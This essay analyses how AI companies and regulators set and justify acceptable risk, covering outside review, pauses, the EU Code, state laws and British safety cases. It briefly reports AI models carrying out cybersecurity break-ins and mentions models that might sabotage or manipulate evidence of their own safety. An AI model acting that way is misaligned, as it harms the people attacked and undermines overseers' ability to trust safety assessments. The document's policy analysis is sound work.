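Preparing for outside review can reveal gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a July search found three break-ins by the company's models but missed some records. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer. The records contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as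 serious.

### Could a negative review stop a release?

A negative outside review couldn't stop a release by itself under any of these frameworks. At OpenAI, a bad result from outside testers could persuade the Safety Advisory Group to find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive could still approve the model unless the board intervened. OpenAI also decides whether a release warrants outside testing of its safeguards, and the advisory group decides whether to seek an independent opinion on the evidence. Meta consults outside experts where it thinks appropriate, but its own executives make the release decision.

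Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but the review comes late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the Risk Report, which then goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the models may already be on sale. When METR published its critical review in May, people had been using Opus 4.6 for months. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's and says it may require this later. That would help, but it still wouldn't put the review ahead of a model's release.

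Even this late review is mandatory only if the trust requests it or if a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and its redactions must be so important that the public can't assess its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether each condition is met, although the board or the trust can also decide that the second one is. Each year, a third party separately checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, but this check explicitly doesn't cover whether the outcomes were safe.

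When a formal review does take place, its terms are fairly good. Reviewers see nearly everything, examine whether the redactions are justified, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic wants their judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, but it doesn't commit to changing its decisions in response.

So far, the clearest effect of these reviews has been on Anthropic's documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and a revised version that Anthropic had sent it, and expected the public text to change accordingly. METR also expected changes to the public report after its May review. Better documents are worth having, particularly when employees, directors and investors can use them to press for a different decision. But a company can correct a weak argument for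 a release without reconsidering the release itself.

The companies' commitment to the White House to hire outside auditors may add to this scrutiny. So far, in each of its reviews in May, October and November, METR has criticized or qualified Anthropic's case but accepted the company's rating of the risk. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the rating was wrong and the risk was too high.

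## What ends a pause, and what reopens a settled judgement?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly don't have a separate rule for ending a pause. Work can resume once the safeguards are judged good enough, so a vague standard for safeguards makes the condition for resuming vague too. In November 2026 Anthropic announced three holds on its own work. Two end when Anthropic is satisfied, and the third ends after 14 days regardless of what has been found.

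### Conditions about safety and conditions about rivals

| Company and version | What stops | What ends the halt on safety grounds | What else can end or loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Development of a Critical model | OpenAI specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | A rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and three further conditions hold |
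| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Development and deployment of a "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Release of a High model | Safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model | Nothing in this rule |

Meta's rule is the clearest of the three because Meta can end a pause only by making the model safer. OpenAI can satisfy its rule partly by writing a standard, as it did for Astra while some work on the model continued.

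Anthropic's rule also lets a pause end if a rival catches up. Anthropic judges its own lead, and a significant lead may be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described American frontier companies in his November essay as "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The companies have written even less about when they may drop a heightened safeguard. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises measures that are "equally or more robust" over time, so protection isn't supposed to weaken. Its recommendation for models that automate AI research is more flexible. Security should be roughly at RAND's level 4, but companies should set it against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies inside such a regime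 would not have to treat each other as potential thieves, so if governments created one, the recommended protection could fall without any change in the model. This is close to a condition for relaxing a safeguard, though Anthropic doesn't define a credible regime.

### What would end Anthropic's November measures?

The largest measure was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the explanation on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had decided, without any incident prompting it, that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had, and it wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment.

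Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This is a different test from the higher standard that was the reason for the delay, because a company can be satisfied with its progress and still fall short of that standard. Neither test comes with a measurement that would show whether it has been met.

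Anthropic has published some evidence of its effort. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. This is substantial effort, but the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many remain or whether a thief could still access the model weights.

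The second measure is a pause on the general release of new frontier models. It holds back models that Anthropic has already trained, though some news reports merged it with the training delay. Amodei, as quoted by Johnson, said the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which Anthropic had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is the better of the two conditions because it identifies the safeguard that fell short. However, any improvement would satisfy the first phrase, and the second does not specify the standard.

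Anthropic's written policy doesn't fill the gap. It requires classifiers to be as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed. If the same classifiers are at issue here, they could meet that requirement and still fall short of the standard Amodei had in mind. The automated jailbreak-finding system that Anthropic finished in October could help it set a clearer test. Anthropic could publish how much effort the system needed to break the old classifiers, and how much more it must need to break the new ones before they are released.

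The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period.

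This condition is much easier to check because it depends only on the calendar. Someone inside the company could compare the date training finished with the date researchers first used the model, though they would still have to know which models count as advancing the frontier and when training counts as finished. But the wait ends on day 14 even if the tests are incomplete or the results are worrying. Anthropic could hold the model back longer, but the waiting period wouldn't require it to.

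### Who judges?

Anthropic judges all of this itself. Extending the training delay depends on whether "we", meaning Anthropic, are satisfied. Johnson reports that embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture have "employee-like access", so outsiders may at least see the evidence.

Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly set a condition for ending the November delay, because the company presented the delay as voluntary. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. That freedom made the delay possible, but it also let the company decide when to resume.

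Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He says a "well-defined administrative process" would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He also proposes a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic's own measures include no equivalent process or agency. Lifland doubts that a process could remove the contested judgments, given the current state of risk assessment, but he still supports the government power and prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

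Without a published test, it is also hard to know how much of a pause this is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a blatant deception. That seems plausible, and there is no evidence that the delay is fake. But if training starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met a demanding standard or merely reached the planned date.

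### How much time do the measures buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay's effect using its model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Lifland reports that, in the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that the pretraining run waits while other research and development continues.

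That assumption probably explains most of the gap between six weeks and three days. If researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, the run that starts in January can use them, and Anthropic recovers much of the lost time. The figure is still a model's output, and nobody can check it against what would have happened without the delay.

The waiting period could matter more because it applies again with each new frontier model. The table gives estimates from Lifland and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence.

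| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He generously assumed that the longer period began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. The 14-day figures depend on the company keeping the wait in place throughout the acceleration, which is more than Anthropic has promised. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers carry on during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

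Whether two to three days is disappointing depends on what the training delay was for. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and the delay may well hurt Anthropic. If the company uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have served its main purpose even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. But it gives governments very little extra time to prepare. Häggström, who thinks development should stop altogether, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a precipice in thick fog.

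Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what kind of limit works best. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to limits on the computing power used for AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking models until their safeguards catch up, because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power. Such a limit can work without anyone deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough, which is an advantage while the standards are so vague, but a company gains no extra freedom by improving its safeguards.

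### How an accepted risk is reopened

A company that ends a pause has accepted the risk that remains, but the facts behind that decision can change. The most obvious change is a new capability, which can appear without a new model. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". Better techniques, or better software built around the model, may reveal abilities that the original testers missed.

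A decision to accept a risk because a model's capabilities are limited is therefore likely to expire. Anthropic expects the argument that its models won't commit sabotage to start out simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive. For models that automate AI research, it recommends an even higher standard of evidence, because those models might have manipulated the evidence of their own safety.

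Safeguards can also turn out to be weaker than the company believed. After Anthropic discovered that classifiers were missing on its contractor platforms, it raised an earlier risk rating even though the models hadn't changed.

OpenAI records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may stop holding, which could help it catch such problems. Two invented examples are a jailbreak that stays public for more than a week and a vetted customer who turns out to be an impostor. After release, OpenAI also uses threat intelligence, automated detection and human review to identify when it needs more safeguards. If it published the conditions with each release, outsiders could watch for them too.

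Anthropic relies more on its schedule of Risk Reports. Reports can be up to six months apart, and the cutoff for each can be up to 30 days before it, so a change just after one cutoff might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic can also issue updates about individual models between reports, and it refined its approach to these updates in May 2026.

Apart from periodic reviews at the stealth level, Google DeepMind relies on events to trigger reassessment. It reassesses a new version of a model if added capabilities could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk, which avoids repeating work for trivial updates. But Google has to form a view of the risk before it decides whether to assess it. The rule also wouldn't trigger a reassessment if a new jailbreak worked on an unchanged model.

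A company with dangerous models needs to review its judgements both on a schedule and when certain events occur. A scheduled review can find slow changes that nobody noticed, while an event should prompt a response within days if somebody notices it.

### Why the judgment is never final

Suppose that in March a company accepts the risk of offering a biology model to customers through a filtered chatbot. In May, a customer connects it to laboratory equipment. In July, someone publishes a jailbreak. In September, every DNA supplier begins screening its orders. The model's weights stay the same, but the first two changes probably increase the risk and the last one probably reduces it. The March decision covered a particular model with particular safeguards and users, so it doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable in July.

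For the same reason, a company can't simply extend an acceptance to a new setting. It might reasonably release a model to the public behind strong filters and still refuse to give vetted scientists an unfiltered version, because the safety of that version depends on the vetting. An acceptance also doesn't always carry over to the next model. Anthropic allows that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so developers needn't start again with every release. This is sensible as long as someone checks that the new model belongs in the category.

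Reopening a judgement helps only if somebody can still act on it. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can add filters, restrict who uses it or withdraw it, as the US government forced Anthropic to do with two models in June 2026. None of this works once a company has published a model's weights, so before publishing them it has to allow for jailbreaks, tools and attackers that don't exist yet, and it should leave a much wider safety margin than it would for a model it can switch off.

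## Does the law require companies to say what risk is acceptable?

Only the European Union comes close to requiring companies to say what risk is acceptable, and mainly for those that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must write down how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify the method, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable by that method, but the EU does not set the acceptable level itself. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state sets an acceptable level of risk or requires the framework to include one.

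A duty to state a criterion is much weaker than a duty to meet one set by someone else. Suppose a law requires every factory on a lake to publish how much mercury it considers safe to release each year, and to stay below that amount. A factory that writes "50 kilograms" and releases 40 has obeyed the law, even if 40 kilograms is enough to poison the fish. Publication helps the neighbors, who can now see the figure and dispute it, but the factory doesn't have to cut its releases unless a regulator can set a lower limit.

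### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply (full text in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The code's safety and security chapter contains a more detailed rule on accepting risk than either state law does.

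A company that signs the chapter must divide each systemic risk into tiers. It must define them by what a model can do, though it may also use estimates of risk or the model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company then describes how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and explains why this ensures that both are acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

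The company also has to leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a tier begins at projects that take an expert 40 hours, and a new model completes 30-hour projects in tests. If the company's past tests typically showed only two-thirds of what a model could do, the true figure may be 45 hours, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. OpenAI's one published example of a margin allows for abilities that tests missed but not for failing safeguards.

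A signatory of the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Anthropic dropped a stronger version of this promise from its own policy in February 2026. Because it signed the Code, it is still committed to holding back a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it decides which risks are unacceptable.

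The word "measurable" applies only to the tiers, and the Code is much looser about what has to happen after a model reaches one. A framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, and the company may estimate risk in words such as "moderate". The Code doesn't define "acceptable", so a company could set precise tiers and then accept any risk that its executives rate as moderate, as long as it explained why.

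The company must give this explanation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, in a report due by the time the model goes on sale. The report must justify in detail why the company accepts the risks. It must also include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, a requirement that is the source of OpenAI's similar promise. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report. But the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. In some cases the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, and the public receives at most a summary of it.

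Some published frameworks don't seem to meet even the drafting rules. OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and Microsoft's has no risk levels for manipulation or loss of control, although both companies signed the Code. They may have given the AI Office fuller versions.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) points out that Meta must still comply with the AI Act. Meta can try to show another way that it has reduced systemic risks, so the Code's detailed rules on stating acceptance criteria don't bind it directly.

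Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act. The Office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

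These powers could let the AI Office overrule a company's idea of acceptable risk, because it can require the company to add safeguards when it finds a serious systemic risk. Christoph also describes a procedure in which a company offers commitments and the Commission makes them legally binding. If a company offered to keep successful jailbreaks below a certain rate, for example, that rate could become a legal limit for that company.

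The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

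It is doubtful that the office has enough staff to dispute a company's safety argument. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A small unit can check whether a company has stated its criteria much more easily than whether those criteria are safe.

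### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power, though a state agency must review the definitions every year.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The section doesn't define adequacy or require the company to state what remaining risk it would accept, so xAI's "overall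 judgment based on all the available evidence" is probably enough to comply.

The duty to comply still makes a difference, because a company that breaks its own published rule also breaks the law. But enforcing whatever companies write also gives them a reason to commit to less. While xAI's framework contained its 1-in-20 limit, a model that exceeded it could have exposed the company to a penalty. After xAI dropped the number in June 2026, a violation became much harder to prove. There is no evidence that xAI made the change for this reason.

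A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company that described a safeguard, unaware that it wasn't running, would therefore have to show that its mistake was reasonable.

California's SB 53 specifies how severe a catastrophic harm must be, but not how likely. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York also uses the words "foreseeable" and "material". Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise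 Act* quotes a lawyer who thinks these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

The definition lets a company exclude the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broad AI model these companies build. A company could therefore exclude the risk from a chatbot's answer if a textbook gives much the same information, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Google's framework allows a comparison with other public models that this definition rules out, at least for information.

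California's legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would partly depend on developers taking due care. They didn't claim to have set a safety standard. A California Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor vetoed in 2024.

### New York lost its ban

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act briefly went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". She signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removes the ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

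It also drops a requirement for annual independent audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's own expert group had recommended outside audits, but neither state's final law requires them.

| | Must the company state what risk is acceptable? | When must it hold back a model? | Who sets the level? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
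| EU Code and AI Act | Yes, if it signed the safety chapter | When it finds the risk unacceptable, or the AI Office orders it | The company, though the AI Office can intervene | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | No | When its own framework requires it | The company | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE, December 2025 | No | When release would create an "unreasonable risk" | The law, in words only | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
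| RAISE, March 2026 | No | When its own framework requires it | The company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amended act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York only until it has filed a statement with its corporate names, addresses, contacts and certain owners, and paid a fee. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these statements and can write rules, including further reporting or publication requirements. The office might be able to make companies publish the level of risk they accept, but it would probably need a new law to set a level itself.

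### A framework written to these rules

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (last updated 18 November 2025) is a template for companies that must satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53, with notes that trace clauses to one or the other. METR warns that it does not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and that the text may not fully comply with the rules.

The template's section on acceptance shows how little a company may need to commit to in order to comply. The imaginary company considers test results, the likely severity and probability of harm, and "appropriate safety margins", then compares the model's risk tier with the strength of its safeguards. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it won't proceed until more safeguards make the risk acceptable. The template doesn't say how the company would recognize an acceptable risk.

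METR's tiers are far more exact, but they also show how much freedom a company has in setting its own. In the August 2025 version, a model reached the tier for AI research if it could succeed half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least 8 hours. By November, METR had raised the threshold to 40 hours and the recommended security from RAND's level 3 to level 4. Both versions have a measurable tier, as the Code requires, but a model that manages 20-hour projects would need the extra protections only under the August version.

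The August version also contained a much better test of safeguards than most real frameworks do. Before releasing a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons, the company would verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" could not find a universal jailbreak, which an auditor could check. METR added that the safeguards it listed might not be sufficient for their tier, so the example wasn't meant as a recommended standard. But it shows that a company can set a definite test before a law requires one.

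### The federal government withdrew two models

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and, once, on force. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

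The January standards may matter more than the December hiring, because auditors need standards to audit against. Standards for internal controls could require a company to document its decisions, separate the people who assess risks from those who sell the product, and report failures to its board. But a company could do all of this and still accept too much risk. Companies would have to say what risk is acceptable only if the standards also required them to state a limit.

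On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Earlier in June, a presidential order had set up a voluntary system for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

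There is no known published test for deciding when the models could return. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models came back because they had become safer, because officials had changed their minds about the danger, or for some other reason. The government showed that it could enforce a limit on risk, but other companies still can't tell where the limit is or how to stay within it.

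### Who should set the level?

Companies have a reasonable claim to set the acceptable level of risk themselves, at least for now. They know their models best, and the science is changing quickly. If a legislature had copied METR's 8-hour tier into a statute in August 2025, the number would no longer have matched METR's own view three months later. A small agency might also choose a bad limit, and one that is too loose can do damage, because a company that meets it can tell the public and the courts that its model is officially safe.

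The argument for having governments set the acceptable level of risk is that the people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the company's level and cannot change it. A common limit would also ease the competitive problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for weakening its policy, because its rivals would have to meet the limit too. Governments already set such limits in other industries, including aviation.

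The public has a stronger claim than companies to decide how much risk it should have to bear, because that is not a technical question and a company's engineers have no special authority on it. How likely a model is to help with an attack is a technical question, and the answer will change with each new model and jailbreak, so the case for letting companies choose the tests is stronger. A government could set the acceptable level of risk and let companies propose ways of showing that they meet it, with a regulator to check the evidence.

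A vague public standard can still be useful if someone outside the company applies it. "Unreasonable risk", the phrase New York deleted, is no more precise than "acceptable level". But under the original act, the state could have taken the question of what it meant to court, so the company would not have been the final judge of its meaning.

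## How do other industries justify residual risk, and could AI companies do the same?

Britain already divides the work in this way for nuclear and chemical plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator writes a safety case, an argument that its remaining risks are acceptable, and government inspectors decide whether the argument is sound. Both use published guidance on how much risk is too much.

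AI companies could write arguments of this kind now, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to. Proving that a safeguard almost never fails is much harder for them than for most engineers, because attackers adapt and models change every few months. But a company can state how much risk it would accept without solving that problem first.

### How a safety case works

The method began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

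The argument starts from a claim that one system is safe enough for one use in one setting. An invented example for AI is, "This chatbot, with its current filters, is acceptably safe to offer to the public." Offering the same model without filters would need a new argument.

Under the top claim, the company lists the hazards and argues that it controls each one well enough. For a known pathogen, it might claim that the model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, that a filter catches most of what gets through, and that staff close an abuser's account within a day. Each claim needs evidence, such as red-team results or records of response times. The company also has to explain why the three measures together are enough, because a patient attacker could still succeed even if all three claims were true.

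People often skip that explanation. Feakins and colleagues found that a template for hacking risks, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped develop, went straight from the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" to the evidence, with no argument connecting them. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, someone still has to argue that a real attack wouldn't be easier and that a determined user couldn't get more out of the model than the testers did.

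Then someone who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it. For many dangerous sites in Britain, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government's workplace safety regulator, do this. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* guides them in judging, case by case, whether an operator has reduced its risks far enough. Engineers should begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date, even after approval, until they scrap the system.

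None of this settles how much risk is acceptable, which somebody has to decide separately. AI companies tend to merge that decision with the argument that a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels", but didn't define those levels. Google's requirement for a safety case at Critical levels and Anthropic's newer "strong argument" also leave acceptable risk undefined.

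### Britain's three regions of risk

HSE first published an account of tolerable risk in 1988, for nuclear power. Many people were worried about industrial dangers, and HSE believed the public "ought to have available to them an accurate account" of the risks and of how industry controlled them. Its later guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sorts the risks from any hazard into three regions and gives rough figures for the risk of death.

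| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available |

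In the middle region, where the risk is already under the limit, the operator must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE traces this test to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court held that a company must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. The test is deliberately weighted toward safety, so a company can refuse a safeguard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

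Suppose a filter would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 1 in 1,000. On average, it would save ten lives a year. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was £1 million for each death prevented, so the filter would be worth about £10 million a year. Under ALARP, the company would have to install it if it cost £10 million a year, and probably if it cost £15 million. HSE considered a figure above £1 million appropriate for dangers to which people are strongly averse.

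ALARP is stricter than the balancing that AI companies describe. Google wants safeguards that balance safety with innovation, and Anthropic has asked whether reducing one risk further would pass a cost-benefit test for society. ALARP would require them to adopt a safeguard even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and neither company has promised to do that.

HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, a British construction worker's yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most everyday safety comes from established good practice. AI companies have much less established practice to rely on, so a limit would probably matter more to them than to a builder.

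American aviation rules define the standard for the worst failures qualitatively. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of that type. Engineers usually translate this as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and the agency's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate the average probability and justify the assumptions and data behind it.

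The verbal standard and the numerical one are consistent. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour has about a 9% chance of happening anywhere in the fleet over that time. An AI company could adopt the verbal standard even before it had a number it trusted. It could promise to release a model only if it expects that no user will cause severe harm with it while it is in service. Applying that standard would still require judgment, but it is much more definite than "sufficiently minimize".

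### What the Nimrod safety case missed

A bad safety case can be worse than none because it makes people feel safe when they aren't. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a year or two earlier.

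The official inquiry's 2009 report called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, gave more detail in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the plane. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel was close to very hot pipes. Engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in preparing the case, and few knew it existed.

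Haddon-Cave listed a dozen failings in military safety cases generally and called the result "paper safety". Authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but didn't check that the argument was sound. The finished documents sat on shelves.

Two of these failings have close parallels at Anthropic. Its yearly outside check covers procedures and not outcomes, and its classifiers were missing from its contractors' conversations. In an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, a former railway inspector complained of auditors who "tended to chase paper trails" and didn't check what was happening on the ground. An auditor who tested the classifiers on every platform would probably have found Anthropic's gap within days.

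Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but make them shorter and keep them up to date, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety. He recommended an article by the engineer Tim Kelly, who warned that a case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to attack it, and that the attacker is often missing. The Nimrod case did have an independent adviser, a company called QinetiQ, so involving an outsider isn't enough unless the outsider challenges the substance of the case.

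Haddon-Cave also wanted the military to write its safety cases in-house, but he was advising a customer that had left the job to its supplier. An AI company is the supplier, so his advice doesn't support AI companies writing their own.

### Illustration: how rarely would safeguards have to fail?

HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This is an example of what a numerical limit might require of an AI company.

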